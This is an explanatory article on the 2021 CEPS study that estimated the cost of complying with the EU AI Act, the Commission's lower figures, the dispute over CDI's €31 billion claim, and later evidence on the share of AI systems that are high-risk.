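# CEPS and Andrea Renda on the EU AI Act: the 2021 cost study, the dispute over it and later commentary

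## CEPS, Andrea Renda and the 2021 study for the European Commission

The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) is a think tank in Brussels that works on European Union policy, including financial markets and digital regulation. In April 2021 it completed, with the consultancies ICF and Wavestone, a study for the European Commission on the rules the Commission was preparing for artificial intelligence (AI). The study supported the Commission's assessment of what became the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, in force since August 2024. Andrea Renda, who has a doctorate in law and economics, led the project. The later dispute about this "support study" concerned its cost estimates, but about 90 of the 145 pages of its main text cover the harms that AI can cause, the rules in other countries, and the answers to a public consultation.

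### CEPS and Renda before the study

Renda had long worked on measuring regulatory costs, often for the Commission. He led a pilot project on administrative burdens and three assessments of the cumulative cost of EU rules, according to the profile *Andrea Renda* on geopolitique.eu. Renda, Schrefler and colleagues also wrote *Assessing the costs and benefits of regulation* (2013), a general study that CEPS delivered to the Commission. He sat on the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which drafted the EU's ethics guidelines for AI. He has been CEPS's Director of Research since November 2023, according to CEPS's biography *Andrea Renda*.

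In 2018 Renda chaired a CEPS task force on AI. Joining cost €1,500 for corporate members of CEPS, €5,000 for non-members and €300 for civil society groups and academics, according to CEPS's meeting notice, *Artificial Intelligence*. Google, Facebook, Microsoft, IBM and Intel took part, alongside academics and staff of EU institutions.

*Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, 2019) summarises the discussions and makes 44 recommendations. Several favoured a lighter approach than the EU eventually took. The task force did not find sufficient grounds for public certification of AI or for mandatory standards, partly because standards organisations were already writing their own and partly because it was too early to tell how the market would develop. For the ethics guidelines it preferred "monitored self-regulation", in which companies would apply the guidelines voluntarily and the Commission would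 consider further action only if AI services seemed unlikely to comply. However, the task force also wanted the strictness of the standards to depend on what a system was for, with the most ambitious ones kept for uses such as public services, an idea that resembles the later law.

Two years later Renda's team was estimating the cost of binding requirements and third-party certification. He had not necessarily changed his mind, since the Commission set the subject of the contract, and the 2019 recommendations allowed for firmer measures if voluntary ones failed.

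CEPS finances itself through research projects, membership fees and events. The chart in CEPS's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts grants and contracts from EU institutions at about 46% of income (the accompanying text has "just over 40%"), foundation grants at 16%, membership at 13.5% and projects for private organisations at just under 12%. No member may contribute more than 2.5% of annual income. The corporate members in 2025 included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The shares may have differed when CEPS wrote the study. CEPS takes money both from the institution that proposed the AI Act and from companies that must comply with it. These funders have different interests, and neither source of funding is evidence of a slant in the study.

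DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, commissioned the study. CEPS worked under a framework contract through which the department buys support for impact assessments and evaluations, according to the project page, CEPS's *Study to support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. Thirteen people signed the final report, six from CEPS, four from ICF and three from Wavestone. In the legal notice at the front of *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* by Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), the Commission attributes the views to the authors and does not guarantee the accuracy of the data.

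### The AI Act and the steps that led to it

The Act regulates AI systems according to the risk of their use. The European Commission's overview *AI Act* distinguishes four levels. The law bans practices at the highest level, such as social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet. Eight of the nine bans have applied since February 2025, and the ninth, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, applies from December 2026. High-risk systems, the next level, can seriously endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Examples are software that scores exams, sorts CVs or decides who gets a loan, and AI components in robot-assisted surgery. These systems must meet the Act's main requirements, although a 2026 amendment postponed the date from which they must do so. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, have transparency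 duties, and the many remaining systems have few or no duties.

Most duties for high-risk systems fall on the *provider*, the company that develops a system or puts it on the market. The *deployer*, such as an employer using CV-sorting software, has fewer. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the legal requirements. Depending on the type of system, the provider does this itself or hires a *notified body*, an independent organisation that public authorities have authorised to do such checks. The provider also needs a *quality management system* (QMS), a set of documented procedures to ensure that its products meet the rules.

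In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper, a discussion document that sketched five requirements for high-risk AI, covering training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy. For other AI applications it suggested a voluntary label. The CEPS team analysed the responses to the public consultation that followed. Because there was no legal text yet, it based its cost estimates on the White Paper's five requirements. It finished its manuscript in April 2021. On 21 April the Commission published its proposal for the Act together with its own impact assessment, the official analysis of the options and their effects. The support study was used in that assessment but is a separate document, which the Commission lists on the page *Study supporting the impact assessment of the AI regulation*.

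### Harms, foreign rules and the consultation

The review of harms covers literature, court cases and reports by public bodies and campaign groups. Renda and colleagues found strong evidence that certain uses of AI can affect every right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Discrimination was the most widely documented harm. They also covered the manipulation of opinion, facial recognition and automated decisions by governments. Police forces in more than half of the member states, they noted, already used AI for predictive policing and law enforcement. In a second review, on safety, they found that risks can arise at any stage from design to use, and that existing liability rules dealt badly with AI.

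Their main conclusion was that risk comes more from a system's use and context than from the technique. They illustrated this with generative adversarial networks, a method for producing synthetic images. Shops use it to let customers try on clothes virtually, artists to make paintings, and engineers to fill gaps in training data. The same method also produces deepfakes, which can spread disinformation, so a law that regulated the technique would treat all four uses alike.

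The authors therefore concluded that the organisation deploying a system would have to assess its effects on rights, because only it knows the context. This does not fit easily with the eventual law, which regulates by use but puts most of the duties on the provider. The authors also concluded that risk assessment should include human oversight from the start, because a system that only advises a person may be less dangerous than one that acts alone. But they warned that people who work with an AI adviser tend to accept its suggestions and lose the skill to question them, and that liability rules can make this worse if employees can be blamed for overruling the machine.

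The review gives legislators evidence that such harms occur and are varied. It gives little idea of how often they occur, so legislators cannot use it to estimate how much harm a given requirement would prevent. The authors called their list of risks to fundamental rights limited and non-exhaustive.

The study compared national policies in seven countries. Australia and Singapore had voluntary frameworks, and Japan had guidelines for contracts on data and AI. Canada had binding rules, but only for automated decisions in government. The United Kingdom had guidance for public bodies and guidance on data protection, and the United States had draft guidance that left regulation to each agency in its own sector. In Germany, an official commission on data ethics had proposed five levels of "criticality", with a full or partial ban at the highest. Renda and colleagues concluded that no country had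 yet attempted a comprehensive law covering AI in all sectors. The EU therefore had no precedent for what such a law would cost or achieve, and they had to draw on related fields such as medical devices for their cost estimates.

For the consultation, the team analysed 408 position papers from companies, associations, campaign groups and others, as well as 6,667 free-text answers to 18 questions. The most frequent concern in the papers was the definition of high risk, which at least 74 of them, or 18%, called unclear or in need of improvement. Many criticised a division into high and low risk as too crude, and at least six cited the German five-level scheme. The Commission's proposal a year later had more than two levels, but the study offers no evidence that these papers were the reason.

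At least 23% of the papers broadly agreed with the White Paper on the five requirements and at least 12% disagreed, while more than half did not mention the requirements. At least 46 papers (11%) mentioned compliance costs and at least 29 (7%) mentioned administrative burdens. Up to 344 papers (84%) expressed no explicit concern about costs.

To find the main arguments, the analysts took no more than three central points from each paper, so a respondent who raised the definition of high risk as a fourth point would not appear among the 74. The authors therefore asked readers to put "at least" before every such figure. The 84% is a maximum for a similar reason, and silence about costs is weak evidence that a respondent expected them to be low. The papers are also not a representative sample, because respondents chose to take part and an association with thousands of members counts as one paper.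 The authors noted that campaign groups had partly coordinated some of the free-text answers. The counts show which subjects came up and that opinion on each was divided, but not what share of European companies or citizens held a given view. Because the 23% and 12% are both minimums, they do not support a claim that supporters outnumbered opponents two to one.

### Advice on putting the law into practice

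The study has no chapter comparable to the 44 recommendations of 2019. Its practical advice is scattered through the pages on cost, and some of it came from people the team consulted.

The proposals to help small firms came mainly from participants in interviews and a workshop with experts and industry. Some suggested platforms through which small firms could share the cost of a QMS. Others pointed to Singapore, which subsidises testing for such firms. Participants also suggested that the Commission or national governments give small firms and notified bodies administrative and technical help in the first years. Only eleven people answered the written survey at the workshop. Renda and colleagues themselves wrote that shared systems for testing or legal advice could significantly reduce small firms' costs, but they did not estimate the saving.

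The authors were more definite, and more worried, about notified bodies. In their model, a company could seek certification from such a body in one of two ways. In a *type examination*, the notified body tests the individual product. Under *full quality assurance*, it audits the company's QMS and reviews the documents for each product. Experts from the medical device industry told the team that notified bodies seldom if ever carry out type examinations of products containing software, because they lack the expertise, because nobody can test software exhaustively, and because they fear the legal consequences of missing a dangerous defect.

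The authors considered how this would affect a toy maker whose product contains AI. If no notified body will examine the toy, the company has to take the quality assurance route, which the study estimated would cost many times more for a firm without a QMS. Small firms are the least likely to have one, and the route that looked cheaper for them might not be available in practice. The authors said that public authorities and notified bodies across the EU would need to build up the competence to evaluate AI, which would also lower the overall cost.

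They also thought that the law might need three accompanying standards, on governance, on risk management, and on robustness and accuracy. Without an agreed way to test a system, a notified body can neither do the test nor quote a price for it. The dispute over whether to audit training data remained open. Some stakeholders argued that checking a system's outputs was enough, whereas the White Paper had made training data a separate requirement.

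### Three supply chains

Companies often build AI products from parts made by other companies, and Renda and colleagues asked who should then prove compliance. They considered three cases, all of which CV-sorting software can illustrate. They call the downstream company a "deployer" even when it builds the AI into its own product, which is a wider use of the word than the Act's.

In the first case, a company develops the software itself. It holds the training data, knows how it built the system and seeks the certificate. All five requirements clearly fall on it.

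In the second case, a company buys a finished system and builds it into its own recruitment product without changing the code or the training data. Only the original developer has the data needed to keep the records, but the downstream company must also show that its product complies. The authors found it unclear who would be responsible and expected the two companies to divide the work by contract. They thought it would be cheaper for the developer to obtain a certificate independently, because it may sell the same system to many customers.

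In the third and hardest case, the downstream company retrains the system, say on records of its own past hiring. The original certificate no longer describes the product, since the new data may have introduced a bias that the developer never saw. A notified body would probably have to audit both sets of data. The authors thought the cheapest solution was for each company to seek a separate certificate covering its own training data, with the developer passing on its certificate to support the second assessment.

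They warned that this might not work if the downstream company supplies most of the data, because the developer may then gain little from certification and not bother with it. They therefore advised the downstream company to consider keeping its own records of the data that came from the developer. Systems built on open-source components or pre-trained models are also difficult, because the company that uses them may be unable to find out what the training data were.

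The advice also fits poorly with the study's estimate of certification costs, and the study does not reconcile the two. For that estimate, the authors judged that a certificate for the upstream component would bring the downstream company only minimal material benefit, and they left the possibility out of the calculation. If they were right, separate certificates would save less than the third case implies.

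### The options that the study priced

Renda and colleagues estimated the cost of applying the five requirements to all AI systems and the cost of applying them only to high-risk systems, which they assumed to be a tenth of the total. They acknowledged that the real proportion was unknown and would depend on the legal definition, and that companies might respond to the law by moving investment out of regulated uses.

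The Commission chose between the alternatives, and its proposal limited the main requirements to high-risk systems. The study's totals for the whole AI market therefore apply to a broader law than the one the Commission proposed.

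## How the study calculated the cost of complying with the Act

Renda and colleagues used the Standard Cost Model, which almost all EU governments use to estimate the cost of a rule. The analyst lists the tasks that the rule creates, estimates how long a normally efficient company needs for each, multiplies the time by an hourly wage, and adds purchases such as outside testing. The team chose the German government's version because it comes with standard tables of task times. The analyst classifies a task, such as checking data or holding an internal meeting, as easy, moderate or complex, and looks up the minutes in the table. The team used a wage of €32 an hour, Eurostat's average for the information and communication sector.

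To represent a typical product, the authors defined an "AI unit" as €170,000 (about $200,000) worth of AI development. They took this figure from price guides on commercial websites, which they cited in one place for a range of $100,000 to $300,000 and in another for $6,000 to $300,000. Because a unit is an amount of money, a system that costs €340,000 to develop counts as two units and bears twice the compliance cost. The authors considered the exact value of a unit unimportant because they asked experts to judge compliance costs as a share of it.

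### The five requirements

The estimates for one unit are as follows.

| Requirement | Minutes of work | Labour at €32 an hour | Purchases | Dedicated staff, per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 5,180.5 | €2,763 | – | – | €2,763 |
| Records | 2,231 | €1,190 | – | €3,200 | €4,390 |
| Information for users | 6,800 | €3,627 | – | – | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | 1,620 | €864 | €500 | €6,400 | €7,764 |
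| Robustness and accuracy | 4,750 | €2,533 | €5,000 | €3,200 | €10,733 |
| All five | 20,581.5 | €10,977 | €5,500 | €12,800 | €29,277 |

The total is 17.2% of the value of a unit.

Robustness and accuracy is the most expensive requirement. The authors allowed 1,205 minutes for accuracy, which includes calculating a suitable measure of it, explaining that measure to laypeople and testing the system on outside data. They allowed 2,405 minutes for robustness, which includes looking for weaknesses, describing the system's limits and testing it with inputs designed to mislead it. Security takes another 1,140 minutes. The total is 4,750 minutes, or about 79 hours, which cost €2,533. The authors added €5,000 for outside security testing and €3,200 for 5% of a data scientist's working year. The €5,000 is at the low end of their own evidence. They put penetration testing, in which specialists try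 to break into a system, at €5,000 to €10,000. They also priced 30 hours of outside security work at €5,000, although at their rate of €200 an hour it would cost €6,000.

For training data, the longest task is testing the system in proportion to its risks, which takes 28 hours, while disclosing where the data came from takes less than one hour. Where two requirements overlapped, the authors tried to count the work once. For example, keeping a description of the training data is counted under training data and not under records.

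Human oversight did not fit the standard tables well because it can involve very different tasks, such as providing a stop button in a driverless car or having an official review refused benefit claims. The authors therefore assumed that a company would use 10% of a data scientist's time, buy €500 of software and train its staff. They discussed the estimates with companies at a workshop and sent out a questionnaire to check their assumptions.

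### From one unit to the European market

To estimate the cost for the whole economy, the authors divided forecast spending on AI by €170,000 and multiplied the resulting number of units by €29,277. They used two commercial forecasts, one by Allied Market Research from 2018 and one by Grand View Research from 2020, and assumed that the EU would account for 22% of the world market. For 2025 the steps are:

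| EU, 2025 | Lower forecast | Upper forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI | €31.7 billion | €66.3 billion |
| AI units | about 186,000 | about 390,000 |
| Cost if the law covered all units | €5.5 billion | €11.4 billion |
| After the business-as-usual reduction of 36% | €3.5 billion | €7.3 billion |
| If 10% of units are high-risk | €347 million | €726 million |

The authors thought the upper forecast more likely because it was consistent with several recent forecasts. The estimated cost is proportional to the assumed share of high-risk systems, so assuming 5% instead of 10% halves it.

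The business-as-usual (BAU) factor is the share of compliance costs that companies would bear even without the new law. If a company already tests its software for errors, for instance, the cost of that testing is not due to the AI Act. The study had no survey of what companies did, so it used a 2016 index of how intensively each sector uses data, updated to 2020. It treated data-intensive sectors as better prepared, partly because they already had to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law.

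The IT sector had by far the highest score for data intensity. The authors assumed that it would save half of the compliance costs and that every other sector would save in proportion to its score. Transport, with a score about 11% of IT's, would save 5.6%. The average saving across the economy was 9%.

The 36% comes from a further assumption that the other sectors would catch up with IT. The authors raised those sectors' preparedness scores by 5% in 2021 and 10% the year after, then by half in 2023, by three quarters in 2024 and by 100% in 2025. They applied each increase to the previous year's score and capped the scores at IT's level. Transport's score rises sixfold as a result. The authors justified the increases by citing the time companies need to become familiar with the new requirements, and they put the largest increases after 2022, the year they expected the law to be enacted.

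This is a weak basis for a reduction of more than a third. Compliance gets cheaper as companies learn how to do it, but the remaining work is still a cost of the law, and companies would not have made the saving without the law. If the 9% reduction were applied throughout, the cost for high-risk systems in 2025 would be roughly €500 million to €1 billion.

### Certification

The authors assumed that a notified body would also have to certify each high-risk system. For a type examination, they started from the 150 hours a manufacturer needs to prepare the technical documentation for a laptop, which costs €4,800 at €32 an hour. The notified body then spends 16 hours reviewing documents and 19 hours testing, at €400 an hour, and 14 hours auditing data and records, at €300 an hour. Its fee of €18,200 brings the total to €23,000. If another law already requires an assessment of the product, the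 company can combine the two, so the authors halved the documentation and testing costs, which reduces the total to €16,800.

The researchers compared these results with the price of existing certificates. French and Dutch certificates for IT security cost €25,000 to €40,000, and assessing a laptop cost about €24,800. The estimates for AI were somewhat lower but of the same order of magnitude.

To estimate the cost for the whole economy, the study assumed that 70% of high-risk units would qualify for the lower price. This makes the average certification cost €18,660 a unit, or €727 million in total in 2025 on the upper market forecast. Adding the €726 million for the five requirements brings the total to about €1.45 billion. The study published this sum only for the upper forecast. The same calculation for the lower forecast gives just under €700 million.

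### The quality management system

The alternative procedure, full quality assurance, depends on the company's quality management system (QMS). Renda and colleagues estimated that a company without a QMS would pay €193,000 to €330,000 upfront and €71,400 a year afterwards.

The initial sum covers more than the QMS. Setting up the system costs €80,000 to €160,000, and the notified body's audit costs €32,550 to €65,100. A separate system for information security, with its own audit, adds €62,550. Documenting and reviewing the first product costs another €13,000 to €37,500, and the rest is staff training and paperwork. Most of the annual cost is the €62,400 salary of one full-time employee who keeps the QMS up to date.

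A company that already has a QMS would pay €117,750 to €174,800 to upgrade it and certify one product. The column headings in the study's table appear to be swapped, putting the higher figures under companies that already have a QMS, but the text makes clear which figures are which. The study also includes the full €71,400 a year for these companies, although it says their cost of oversight is indistinguishable from business as usual. By that reasoning, their only additional annual cost is €9,000 for the yearly audit.

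The figures come mainly from two interviews with Koen Cobbaert, an expert on medical software at Philips. He described a company with 100 employees that brings one medical device to the EU market. Six of the eleven people who answered the workshop survey considered his estimates the most realistic. The authors chose medical devices because the sector already uses AI and requires similar technical expertise. Even so, one expert's account of one heavily regulated sector is a weak basis for estimating what a maker of recruitment software would pay.

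The study adapted its figures to smaller companies by treating half of most initial costs as fixed and half as proportional to the number of employees. It treated the annual audit and the full-time employee as entirely fixed costs. For a company of 100 people without a QMS, the first-year cost is €264,400 to about €401,000, and the upper figure was later disputed. For a company of 50, it is €216,000 to €319,000. The same formula gives at least €177,000 for a company of ten, more than the cost of developing one AI unit. The full-time employee accounts for much of this, and a company of ten might well give the job to someone part-time.

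### Weak points in the estimates

Most of the experts at the workshop thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. The authors replied that the companies they had consulted operated in the more advanced economies and that an EU average was a reasonable reference. But the average covers everyone in the sector, whereas the tasks call for experienced data scientists and data officers with legal knowledge. Doubling the wage would raise the cost of a unit from €29,277 to about €53,000, or 31% of its value, because the wage affects the cost of both hourly labour and dedicated staff. On the upper forecast, the five requirements would then cost about €1.3 billion in 2025 instead of €726 million. The authors did not make this calculation, which tests how much the estimate depends on the wage. The right figure may lie somewhere in between.

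The cost estimate excludes legal advice. Companies told the team that they would need it for nearly every requirement, especially to reconcile the new rules on data with the GDPR. The team found fees of €250 to €1,600 an hour but had no basis for estimating the number of hours. Ten hours of advice at those rates would add €2,500 to €16,000 per system.

The tables also list several items without a price: redesigning a system so that people can understand its decisions, adding storage so that others can reproduce its results, and buying more training data. The summary table does list €500 for data, but this seems to be the same €500 that the authors had earlier assigned to software for human oversight. A company whose data do not represent the people it serves could spend far more than that on buying or collecting better data.

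The model also sets compliance costs in proportion to development costs. A chatbot that costs €17,000 to develop is a tenth of a unit, so its compliance cost would be about €2,900, less than the €5,000 for a security test. The 17.2% may be a fair average for the market, but it is a poor estimate of a small system's compliance cost.

Two simplifications, by contrast, raise the estimate. The authors assumed that developers break even, so all spending on AI counts as development cost. Developers who make a profit would have fewer units to certify than the model implies. The model also charges each unit separately for staff training and for learning the rules, although a company with several products needs to pay for these only once.

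The authors called it "almost futile" to estimate the economy's one-off costs before anyone had defined the requirements and testing procedures. For the five requirements, they concentrated on the costs in an industry that had already adjusted. They expected higher costs in the first years, when companies would still be learning the rules and too few notified bodies would be competing for their business. They did not estimate the cost to a company of waiting for its certificate.

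The most serious problem is that the €1.45 billion total rests on the assumption that every high-risk unit goes through type examination, although the team knew that notified bodies seldom if ever do this for software. If the procedure is not available, companies need a quality management system (QMS), and the total does not include the cost of setting one up. For every thousand companies that start without a QMS, that initial cost would be €193 million to €330 million, which would replace the cost of type examination for their first products. The study does not estimate how many such companies there are, so readers cannot correct the total from the study alone.

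### The Commission's own figures

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment of the Regulation on Artificial intelligence* (2021) gives much lower estimates. It puts the cost of the requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 per high-risk system, compared with €18,629 in the study after the BAU reduction.

Both start from the same costs per requirement. The Commission left out robustness and accuracy (€10,733), arguing that companies have to make sure their products work anyway, so only those with substandard practices would face this cost. It also left out human oversight (€7,764), which it considered an operating cost for the system's user. The remaining three requirements add up to €10,780, and a business-as-usual reduction of about a third brings this to between €6,000 and €7,000.

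The Commission moved the cost of human oversight from the provider to the user, listing it separately at €5,000 to €8,000 a year. Its treatment of robustness is harder to defend. Renda and colleagues had reduced the combined cost of all five requirements by 36% to allow for what companies already do. The Commission left out robustness, the requirement companies were most likely to be meeting already, and still applied the full reduction to the others, which probably counts some existing practice twice. With robustness included and the same reduction, the cost to the provider would be about €13,700.

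The Commission estimated a cost of €100 million to €500 million for the whole EU in 2025, assuming that 5% to 15% of systems would be high-risk. It added around €100 million for conformity assessment. This is also far below the study's €727 million, because the Commission expected only a minority of high-risk systems to need a notified body. For those systems, it counted €3,000 to €7,500 each for document review, a figure from the study's QMS estimate. It assumed that these companies would already have a QMS and counted only the audit, at €1,000 to €2,000 a day.

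The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2021), which checks the quality of its impact assessments, questioned the figures before publication. It rejected the first draft after a meeting in December 2020. Among other things, it could not tell whether the fixed costs would keep small firms out of the market. It approved the second draft but complained that the text "does not clearly justify the presented cost levels" and did not give their sources. It asked for a detailed explanation of where and why the costs differed from those in the supporting study. The published version names the study as its source and explains why it treats robustness and human oversight separately. Readers can therefore trace the difference, but some costs may still be counted twice.

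The procedures in the adopted Act are closer to the Commission's assumptions than to the study's. Most providers of high-risk systems listed by use, such as software for recruitment, exams or credit decisions, assess conformity themselves. Providers of biometric systems may do so only if they have applied recognised standards. Otherwise a notified body examines their QMS and technical documentation. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the assessment required by the legislation on those products, which is the only route that can still involve a mandatory type examination. The study's figure for certification is therefore probably too high for the law as adopted. However, the Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to have a QMS, proportionate to their size, even if they assess their own products. Neither the study's €1.45 billion nor the Commission's €6,000 to €7,000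 per system includes the cost of setting one up.

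## The dispute over the €31 billion figure and other criticism of the estimates

In July 2021, three months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, the Center for Data Innovation (CDI) estimated that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. CDI is a think tank within the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) in Washington. The author, Benjamin Mueller, took his main figures from the study by Renda and colleagues but attributed them to the Commission's impact assessment. The Commission disputed the estimate within days, and CEPS published a rebuttal in September.

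### The CDI report and the Commission's objections

In the introduction to his 2021 ITIF report, *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, Mueller expected the Act's costs to be high, even without counting lost investment in start-ups or entrepreneurs who moved abroad. His reasons were the Act's long list of high-risk uses, the demanding requirements for each, and the Commission's goal of having 75% of European businesses use AI by the end of the decade.

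Mueller's press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, put the cost at €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20%. A small or mid-sized company with a high-risk system would pay up to €400,000, or about 40% of profits for a business with a turnover of €10 million.

A Commission official told Tech Monitor, a technology news site, that Mueller had multiplied the percentage cost by all investment in AI, although the main requirements applied only to high-risk systems. Mueller answered that the Commission had "arbitrarily" assumed only 10% of systems would be high-risk. By his count, the sectors covered by the high-risk list produced up to 35% of value added in the European economy. He expected the share of regulated systems to grow because many definitions were vague and regulators could extend the list. The official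 replied that the Act did not treat every AI application in those sectors as high-risk.

Mueller was right that the 10% was an assumption, since neither the CEPS team nor the Commission had measured the share. But his 35% measures the size of sectors, not that share. He counted education, finance and insurance, health, IT, technical and scientific activities, social work and critical infrastructure. IT and scientific work are not among the Act's high-risk areas. A count by sector also misses some high-risk systems, because recruitment is a high-risk area and companies in every sector recruit.

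The official also repeated the impact assessment's argument that companies had to make their products robust and accurate anyway. Mueller replied that this, if true, undermined the need for the law. The official answered that the protection of safety and fundamental rights could not depend on companies' good will. Mueller had a point, since work that companies already do is not a benefit of the Act. But it is not a cost of the Act either, and his €31 billion includes it. A company's own testing may also be incomplete, for example if it checks carefully whether its CV-sorting software is accurate overall but not whether it disadvantages women.

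The official complained that the report left out benefits such as legal certainty and public trust. Mueller saw no evidence that a lack of trust was holding back European AI companies, and neither of them quantified the benefits.

### CEPS's reply

On 24 September CEPS published its own response, *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). It repeated the objections about high-risk systems and existing practice, and illustrated the difference between sectors and uses with education, where the proposal covered only systems that assess students or determine who gets access. CEPS called the €31 billion figure a gross exaggeration, but accepted that researchers could reasonably argue for higher or lower estimates than its own and could challenge the 10%.

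CEPS also pointed out that Mueller had cited page numbers that do not exist in the Commission's impact assessment. This mattered because the Commission had left out some costs that the support study included. Haataja and Bryson had already made this criticism in August, in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, a short analysis of the costs to individual organisations. They criticised both the Commission's analysis and CDI's, and urged readers to treat the impact assessment and the support study as separate sources.

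CEPS did not mention that its own study was easy to misread. In its conclusion, Renda and colleagues put the cost of complying with the proposed regulation at "roughly 17% of total AI investment cost", without limiting this to high-risk systems. The next sentence gives totals for a law covering only 10% of AI, so a careful reader could work out what they meant, but others read it as Mueller did. The legal news service DataGuidance put "17% of total AI investment costs" in its headline, and an article published by the World Economic Forum (2022) repeated CDI's claim of an extra 17% on all AI spending.

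### Where the €31 billion comes from

CEPS guessed that Mueller had multiplied 17% by the study's upper forecast of AI spending. That forecast adds up to €182 billion for the EU from 2021 to 2025, and 17% of that is €30.9 billion, which rounds to €31 billion. The study's yearly costs for a law covering all AI, before any business-as-usual (BAU) reduction, are €2.7 billion, €3.8 billion, €5.5 billion, €7.9 billion and €11.4 billion, which add up to €31.3 billion. Mueller's figure for 2025 is slightly lower than the study's, so he probably did not copy the yearly costs.

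The table shows how the five-year total changes with the share of AI that is high-risk. All rows use the upper forecast. The last column adds the cost of certification at the study's average price.

| Share of AI covered | No BAU reduction | With BAU reduction | With BAU reduction and certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | €1.6 billion | €1.2 billion | €2.2 billion |
| 10% | €3.1 billion | €2.4 billion | €4.4 billion |
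| 15% | €4.7 billion | €3.6 billion | €6.6 billion |
| 35% | €11.0 billion | €8.5 billion | €15.5 billion |
| 100% | €31.3 billion | €24.2 billion | €44.2 billion |

The share covered affects the total far more than the business-as-usual (BAU) factor does. Mueller's own share of 35% would reduce his total to €11 billion. Adding certification, which the €31 billion leaves out, would bring it to about €18 billion, even with no deduction for existing practice. Both totals are well below €31 billion, so his defence does not support that estimate.

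In September, Mueller said his figure included the cost of a quality management system (QMS), according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021). This may be true of the €400,000, but the €31 billion matches the study's cost for the five requirements alone. He also said the debate depended on what fraction of AI systems would count as high-risk, which is hard to reconcile with a total that assumes all of them would.

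The spending forecasts are uncertain too. Under the study's lower forecast, the €31.3 billion figure falls to €13.6 billion and the €2.4 billion figure to €1.0 billion. The OECD later estimated AI investment in the EU at about €257 billion in 2023, eight times the study's upper forecast of €32 billion for that year. However, the OECD used a much broader definition, with skills making up 41% of its total and data and equipment 37%. Research and development made up 13%, or about €33 billion, close to the study's upper forecast.

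None of these totals measures what companies actually paid, because the obligations for high-risk systems did not apply in any of the five years. Some companies will still have spent money preparing for them.

### The €400,000 claim

Mueller's figure for small firms had a better basis than CEPS acknowledged. CEPS replied that CDI had probably added the study's upper figure for setting up a QMS, €330,000, to the €71,400 for a year's maintenance. CEPS did not mention that Renda and colleagues had done the same sum to reach their first-year range of €264,400 to €401,450.

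The range is for a company of 100 people that has no QMS. Mueller applied it to a business with up to 50 employees or a turnover of €10 million. For 50 employees, the study's range is €216,000 to €319,000. His figure of 40% of profits implies a profit of €1 million, or 10% of turnover. At that profit, the study's range would be 22% to 32% of profits in the first year, and the annual €71,400 would be about 7% after that. This would still be a heavy cost for a firm's first high-risk product. In its press release, CDI also applied the €400,000 to a company that "deploys" a high-risk system, but the Act requires only providers to have a QMS.

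The Commission official told Tech Monitor that a company paying this much would be a "truly exceptional case", because most of the companies concerned were already subject to product safety law and had a QMS. Mueller replied that this only showed how the Act would favour established companies. He said that if the Commission believed firms would not bear these costs, it should offer to reimburse them.

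His argument about new companies is the strongest part of CDI's case. Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021) developed it in December in *More Than Meets The AI*. They argued that a company founded to exploit a new technology has no QMS, so an estimate based on existing firms misses the products that new firms will decide not to build. The study partly supports them. It warned that the upfront cost could keep small firms out of the market, and some interviewees said they might avoid regulated AI altogether. It also reported that many software companies were having to certify a QMS for the first time under the EU's new medical device rules, which makes the Commission's "truly exceptional" look too confident. But it also said that the negative effects "should not be overstated", and neither the study nor CDI estimated how many firms would stay away.

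Others often repeated the figure without its conditions. According to the World Economic Forum article, any business with a turnover of €10 million would lose 40% of its profits. By contrast, *The Potential Impact of the European Commission's Proposed AI Act on SMEs*, from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, specified that the business had 100 employees and no QMS.

### Evidence on the share of high-risk systems

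In the same December paper, Barczentewicz and Mueller complained that the Commission and several academics had repeated the 10% figure "without supporting evidence". They also argued that the proposal defined AI so broadly that it covered most software. One example was a school using an Excel macro to check whether applicants live in its catchment area. Since the proposal counted logic-based methods as AI and listed school admissions as high-risk, the macro would have to meet all the requirements. Such tools would barely appear in a forecast of AI spending, so their compliance costs would come on top of the study's totals. The adopted Act has a narrower definition, meant to exclude software that only follows rules written by people.

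The German initiative appliedAI, which promotes the use of AI in companies, tested the high-risk share on actual systems. *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) covered 106 systems from a public library of business applications, about ten from each of ten company functions such as purchasing, marketing and human resources. The researchers checked whether each system counted as AI under the draft law, whether the law applied to it, and whether it was banned or high-risk. They classified 19 systems (18%) as high-risk, 44 (42%) as low-risk and one as possibly prohibited. The other 42 (40%) were unclear. The high-risk share could therefore be between 18% and 58%, although the researchers reported from discussions with EU institutions that most of the unclear cases could be low-risk.

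This is some evidence that 10% was too low, but it depends heavily on the sample. Nine of the ten systems in human resources were high-risk, almost half of all the high-risk systems found. Without human resources, the share is 10 out of 96, or just over 10%. The researchers picked similar numbers of systems from each function, whatever companies spend on them, and left out most AI built into products. They also did this work before legislators exempted systems in high-risk areas that pose no significant risk, as appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* acknowledges.

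In *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, the appliedAI Institute for Europe later tried to classify 628 German AI start-ups under the adopted Act. Of the 559 it could classify, 142 (25.4%) were high-risk. The institute used each company's riskiest application, so a start-up with one high-risk product and four harmless ones counts as high-risk. The result is therefore a better measure of how many start-ups the Act affects than of the share of spending it affects.

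The high-risk share was above 10% in both samples, but neither supports a figure close to 100%. If 18% of AI spending were high-risk, the study's method would give a cost of €4.4 billion over five years, or about €8 billion with certification.

### Evidence on costs to individual companies

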